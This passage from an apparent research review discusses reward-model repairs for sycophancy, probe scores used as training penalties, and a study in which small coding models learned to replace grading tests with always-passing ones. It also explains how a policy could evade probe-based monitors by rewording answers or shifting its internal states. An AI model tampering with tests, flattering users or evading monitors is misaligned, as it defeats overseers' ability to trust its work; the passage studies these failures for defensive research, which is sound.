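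The effect on the length of the policy's answers is harder to predict, because the two papers report opposite relationships between agreement and length. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy and excessive length rise together. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight chat models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in all of which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the writer were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. By the formula above, removing the reward for agreement would shorten answers if agreeable answers tend to be longer, as in Beigi and colleagues' experiments, and lengthen them if agreeable answers tend to be shorter.

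The two findings are compatible because the first concerns policies trained to exploit a reward and the second concerns ordinary answers to requests for advice. The association in the second also depends on the measure. When the researchers asked each model separately for a yes-or-no verdict on the writer, the verdict had no reliable relation to the length of the model's advice. An engineer would therefore have to measure the correlation in answers from the chat model they plan to train.

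Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with at least two chat models of different origins, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as answer quality. Tests of agreement repairs should also track praise and, separately, how the policy responds to users who are right. They also suggest repeating a failed repair at partial strength. If some weaker version improves the policy, the repair was only too strong; otherwise, it removed something useful. This would help explain the losses from agreement nulling at full strength, which could have either cause.

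### Probe scores as training signals

Papadatos and Freedman's penalty and Beigi and colleagues' auditor both make a reading of hidden states part of the reward. A policy can then lower that reading either by stopping the measured behaviour or by continuing it in a form that the probe does not recognise.

The reward model's weights don't change, so the policy can influence a probe that reads the reward model only through the text of its answers. If a sycophancy probe relies on phrases such as "You're right", the policy would learn to drop the phrase and still repeat the user's wrong sum. High accuracy on ordinary answers gives little protection, because training pushes the policy towards the answers the probe gets wrong. Retraining the probe on the policy's latest answers corrects these errors as they appear. Beigi and colleagues did this in the first stage but not in the second, where they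 relied on the auditor's earlier training against the hacker.

Researchers can also probe the policy being trained. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) did this with two small chat models that were learning to program and were allowed to alter the tests used to grade them. With no safeguard, both models learned to replace the tests with ones that always passed. Wu and Tang computed a difference-in-means direction for taking shortcuts from 60 pairs of everyday sentences, none about code. This direction separated cheating from honest attempts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57.

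They then measured how far each answer lay along this direction compared with the other answers in its group, as a number of standard deviations $z$. One version of their method changes the reward to

$$r' = r - 2\max(z, 0)$$

Passing all the tests earned 3 points, so an answer with a reading 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average lost all 3. Answers below the average received no bonus, because a bonus would have rewarded the policy simply for lowering its reading. Wu and Tang report that changing the reward suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the direction from the hidden states while the model wrote.

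A probe on the policy's own states can be evaded in a way that a probe on a frozen reward model cannot, because training changes the network being read. The same behaviour may then produce a weaker reading along the probe's direction. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely moved during training, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between the versions before and after. But they made this comparison in runs without the penalty, where changing the direction would not have increased the policy's reward. If a frozen copy of the starting policy read the answers instead, the policy could lower the penalty only by changing the text it writes.

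A penalty based on a probe of the policy's middle layers might spare genuine agreement, because these layers in chat models seem to separate it from sycophantic agreement better than the final layer of a reward model does. But the penalty would still depend on a correctness signal that truth probes often fail to find when a model gives in to a user, and optimisation would push the policy to give in more convincingly.
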